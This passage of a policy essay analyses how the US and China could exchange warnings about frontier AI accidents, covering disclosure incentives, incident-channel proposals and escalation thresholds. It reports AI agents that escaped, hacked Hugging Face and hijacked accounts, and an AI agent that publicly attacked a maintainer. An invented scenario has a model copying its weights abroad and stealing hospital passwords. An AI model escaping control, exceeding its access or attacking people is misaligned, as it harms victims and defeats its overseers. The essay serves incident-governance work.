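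Secrets often get out, though. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival finds out anyway and exploits the accident, and that the state of origin then loses 10 instead of 5 because it also looks dishonest. Disclosure is then the better choice when the chance of help is above 20%. If discovery is more than 75% likely, the state of origin should disclose the accident even to a rival that is certain to exploit it.

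### Markets, blame and secrets

A company that has an accident usually controls the evidence, and it may lose customers if it admits what happened. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum essay, points out that the developer can get the technical facts fastest but faces commercial and political pressure to settle on a coherent story quickly. If the company is a national champion, its government may also want the story settled quickly.

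Officials also fear blame at home. In the United States, they might face hearings and lawsuits. In China, the Communist Party removed the top officials of Hubei and Wuhan early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A provincial official who fears the same might hide an AI accident from Beijing, which would leave Beijing unable to disclose it.

An honest account can also reveal how capable a country's systems are. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models behind the Hugging Face attack included an unreleased one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Foreign intelligence services learned from this that OpenAI had a stronger model and roughly what it could do. The announcement also revealed that the models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

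OpenAI limited the damage by releasing the details in stages. It told the supplier about the flaw, described it publicly without naming the product, and named the product a week later. Governments could do something similar, but a rival can't easily tell careful staging from evasion. Three days after the announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions by saying, truthfully, that the investigation was still going on.

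### Why disclose at all?

The best reason for a state to disclose an accident is that others may find out anyway. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May. Employees can also reveal an accident, and Somani and colleagues want governments to protect those who do.

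Official silence also lets rumours spread. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, recalls his earlier research on the kidnapping of three Israeli teenagers, when a military gag order left the public without official information. People turned to WhatsApp, where claims circulated faster than anyone could check them, and no authority corrected them. If hospitals in Ohio lost their records and nobody explained why, a rumour of a Chinese attack would probably spread the same way.

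A government that gives a warning before the victim notices anything is also much easier to believe than one that denies responsibility afterwards. Suppose innocent governments would send an early warning 60% of the time, and attackers, who want surprise, only 5% of the time. Officials who initially put the chance of an accident at 50% would raise it to about 92% after such a warning. The routine denial in the earlier example raised it only to 51%.

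This reasoning also applies before an accident gets out. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that if a US-led project paused training because of imminent catastrophic risk, the United States should tell China, ideally with evidence China could verify. The United States should then start working towards a treaty to stop such systems from spreading. Without an explanation, Chinese analysts who noticed the pause might suspect that the project had succeeded.

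### What could a rival do, and what would it expose?

| Help from the rival | What the state of origin reveals | What the rival reveals | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn its own network operators | Addresses the system uses and flaws it exploits | Almost nothing | Little |
| Hold back military moves | That the accident is distracting its leaders | Almost nothing | Little |
| Share traces of the system's activity | What it doesn't know about the system's movements | How it monitors its networks | Some |
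| Find and shut down copies on its territory | How to recognise the model | Which of its computers the system entered | A lot |
| Lend experts | Its security systems, and perhaps the model | How much its own experts know | The most |

A rival can warn its network operators without knowing who is responsible. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face told users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity, although it did not yet know whose AI had attacked it. The main danger in sharing details with the rival is that its own hackers could use an unrepaired flaw. The state of origin could send only the addresses until a repair was ready, but the rival's hospitals would be more vulnerable in the meantime.

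A rival can help by restraining its military. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* warns that military action or retaliation can escalate a crisis that AI started, and that AI-enabled weapons used in the response could fail as well. A rival that postpones a naval exercise reduces this danger, and the state of origin can use satellites and radar to check that the ships have stayed in port. The rival can do this without being asked, so the state of origin needn't admit how distracted it is.

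Engineers could use traces of the system's activity, such as network logs, to find where it had gone, but these records could also reveal how the rival's security services detect intruders. The rival could hide its methods by sending only times and addresses, but the engineers would then find it harder to judge whether the records were reliable.

The state of origin could help a rival find copies of the model by sending a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files. Nobody can rebuild the model from the code, so sharing it reveals very little. But the code matches only exact copies, so the search would miss a system that had compressed or altered itself. To find altered copies, searchers would need to know how the model behaves, which would reveal more about what it can do.

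The state of origin worries more about what happens after the search, because it can't check that the rival has deleted every copy or even searched properly.

Visiting experts would see the most, which is why Russia restricted foreign rescuers even after it had asked for help with the Kursk. A state of origin could instead use outsiders who don't work for its rival. OpenAI, for example, brought in the security company CrowdStrike as well as METR and Redwood Research. The state could then share the outsiders' findings with its rival. But Chinese officials might not consider an American company neutral, and a specialist firm both countries trusted would be hard to find over a weekend.

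So a government in trouble can contact its rival before deciding whether to trust it. It can send addresses at once so that the rival can protect itself, and decide about experts later.

### A standing dialogue or a narrow channel?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published two proposals for American and Chinese communication about AI incidents. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, the more ambitious of the two, proposes a standing dialogue in which the countries would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for warnings, and review incidents afterwards. It would start in phases and have military and civilian subgroups, with technical officials and people from industry. The format comes from the two militaries' talks on safety at sea.

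Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh make the narrower proposal in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after the May summit. Their channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts about incidents such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties. The two sides wouldn't use it to argue about who was responsible or to exchange intelligence.

Elmgren and Koh would have civilian agencies run the channel, because military contacts are especially likely to break down during political disputes. One option is for the State Department and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to run the American side, with China's foreign ministry and internet regulator as their counterparts. A call on the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice. China also left the link unused during disputes over Taiwan in 2022 and a balloon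 in 2023.

The voluntary channel is easier to agree on and might satisfy American sceptics. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but opposes any enforceable limits on AI, out of concern that they would help other countries catch up. But a government can stay silent on a voluntary channel when it has the most to hide.

A standing dialogue would put a little more pressure on such a government, since its officials would have to attend a review of the accident afterwards. Of the two proposals, only the dialogue has an obvious place for an accident at a military laboratory. But it has more parts to negotiate, and more meetings that could be cancelled when relations worsen. The proposals are compatible, and Elmgren and Koh suggest that the channel could be part of a wider dialogue or run alongside it. Starting with the channel seems sensible, because it would be useful even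 if the wider dialogue never followed.

### When should a warning go out?

If governments wait for proof of serious harm, most warnings will come too late. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence of eight criteria that sorts incidents into three groups: "escalate" for those that need international coordination, "alert" for those that call for shared information or support, and "discard" for those that need no international response.

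Some incidents skip most of the sequence and escalate before anyone has confirmed harm. This happens if a developer loses control of a system, somebody steals a model's weights, or a model helps with weapons of mass destruction. International health rules similarly require a country to report a single case of smallpox. Near misses can justify an alert if the same failure could happen elsewhere.

Gomez and colleagues leave out intent because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours, and the health rules also apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving it out would greatly help the state where the accident began, which could warn others without first proving its innocence. Elmgren and Koh exclude clearly hostile incidents that investigators have attributed to a state, but officials could send the warning first and move the case to another channel later.

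The two designs would probably treat OpenAI's July escape differently. The escape seems to meet the loss-of-control trigger that Gomez and colleagues propose. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response, and the escape arguably did not meet that definition. But nobody could have known in the first few hours how much harm it would do, so the lower threshold proposed by Gomez and colleagues is safer.

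Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". They rated the incident chosen to represent loss of control, in which an AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work, as only an "alert". So even an apparently automatic trigger leaves room for judgement. The test was also small, and other assessors might have classified some of the cases differently.

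A low threshold will produce false alarms. Suppose one warning in 40 concerns a serious accident, checking each warning burdens the recipient by 1 unit, and early notice of the serious accident benefits it by 100. Over 40 warnings, the recipient bears a burden of 40 for a benefit of 100. But if each warning also burdens the sender with 3 units of embarrassment, two countries that expect to send equal numbers would each bear 160 for a benefit of 100, and neither would want the system. If the embarrassment fell to 1 unit, each would bear 80 and the system would be worthwhile.

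Regular communication can make warnings less embarrassing. If the two sides exchange messages about minor flaws every week, another message doesn't look like a confession. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* suggests starting with low-stakes information and moving gradually to closer cooperation. Rules can also make disclosure less embarrassing. Zhang and colleagues note that under the European Union's code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

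Duty officers could learn to ignore the line if it carries too many routine messages, so an emergency message should look different from a weekly notice. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers of use, partly for this reason. Staff would also need practice before an emergency. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) found in its case studies that governance prompted by a crisis works best when it can draw on existing institutions and expertise.

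Disclosure and help between states both depend on companies telling their own governments about accidents. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers usually see the danger first and have the least incentive to report it. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give developers at most 24 hours after discovering an incident to report anything that weakened the safety claims they had made to the government before releasing the system. The rule is demanding, but even 24 hours may be too long if the government needs another day to decide what to tell a foreign rival.

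### What if talking also helps the rival spy?

Some American supporters of dialogue have given China a reason to say less. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials argued in July 2026 that talks on AI would serve American national security. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said talks show the United States where China is succeeding and failing. Without them, she said, Americans would lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it."

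This may be a good way to persuade Americans who think talks favor Beijing. But Chinese officials can read it too, and Chu's remarks appeared in a Hong Kong newspaper. A Chinese official deciding whether to report an escaped model could reasonably wonder whether the recipient wants to contain the model or study the weakness.

Chu is a former official, and Chinese intelligence agencies surely assumed this already. Similar Russian suspicions didn't stop the Nunn-Lugar programme in the 1990s. The damage to trust is therefore probably modest for simple warnings and larger for detailed ones. Officials could make the standard message safe to send even to a hostile reader by including server addresses and file fingerprints but leaving out how the model works. The recipient would still learn that an accident had happened, but the state of origin might not be able to hide that for long anyway.

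### The first 72 hours

Suppose that on a Friday evening, monitoring software at an AI company in Hangzhou shows that a coding model has left its test environment. Six hours later, engineers find that it has copied its weights to two rented servers abroad, one of them in Ohio.

In one version, the company tells nobody and tries to regain control of the servers before Monday. At hour 20 the copy in Ohio starts stealing passwords from a group of hospitals so that it can rent more servers. By hour 30 the hospitals' security staff have traced some of the traffic to Hangzhou and called the FBI. At hour 36 American diplomats ask the Chinese foreign ministry about it. The ministry, which knows nothing about the accident, denies that China is involved.

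By hour 44 an American official has told a newspaper that China is probably attacking hospitals. Network companies block traffic from Hangzhou, which cuts off the engineers who were watching the copies. The company tells its regulator at hour 60, and Beijing admits the accident at hour 70. This explanation is true, but it contradicts what the Americans heard a day and a half earlier. There are now 40 copies in nine countries, and some officials in Washington want to retaliate.

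In the other version, the company reports to its regulator at hour 8, and Beijing sends a warning at hour 12. Beijing gives the addresses of both servers and the fingerprint of the model's files, says what the engineers don't yet know, and promises an update in six hours. It doesn't name the company or describe the model's abilities.

CAISI passes the addresses to American cloud companies, and one of them isolates the Ohio server at hour 16, before the copy reaches the hospitals. At hour 24 the Americans reply that the server had already contacted three others, including one in Brazil, so somebody has to call Brazil separately. At hour 30 China corrects its estimate of when the escape began. The Americans take this fairly calmly, because China had said in its first message that the time was uncertain.

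The story still leaks at hour 48. Senators demand a ban on Chinese models, and American competitors advertise to the company's customers. By hour 72 the two governments have found and shut down five copies, though an American intelligence agency may have kept one. Being honest has hurt China, but the hospitals are working and nobody in Washington is planning to retaliate.

These outcomes are invented, and an early warning could go worse than this. American officials might study the copy in Ohio for a day before isolating it. The example mainly shows how much depends on the first day. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes that experts preserve and verify the evidence during that day, and that officials decide between hours 24 and 48 whether to warn foreign counterparts, which would be too late for these hospitals.

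Chinese officials could act sooner by following the essay's advice to investigators to separate what they have observed from what they infer. They could report at hour 12 that the weights were on a server in Ohio, and leave the question of why the model had sent them there until later.

Both versions also assume that the company notices the escape immediately, but OpenAI did not. *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* (Paganini, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the company took more than a week to realise what had happened. According to the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began investigating its own breach on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then understood that the two companies were investigating the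 same incident.

So even a completely honest American government could not have sent a warning within 72 hours, but Hugging Face had published its account on 16 July. A channel should also carry warnings from the victim's side, with no culprit named. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have warned Washington about OpenAI's models several days before Washington could have warned Beijing.
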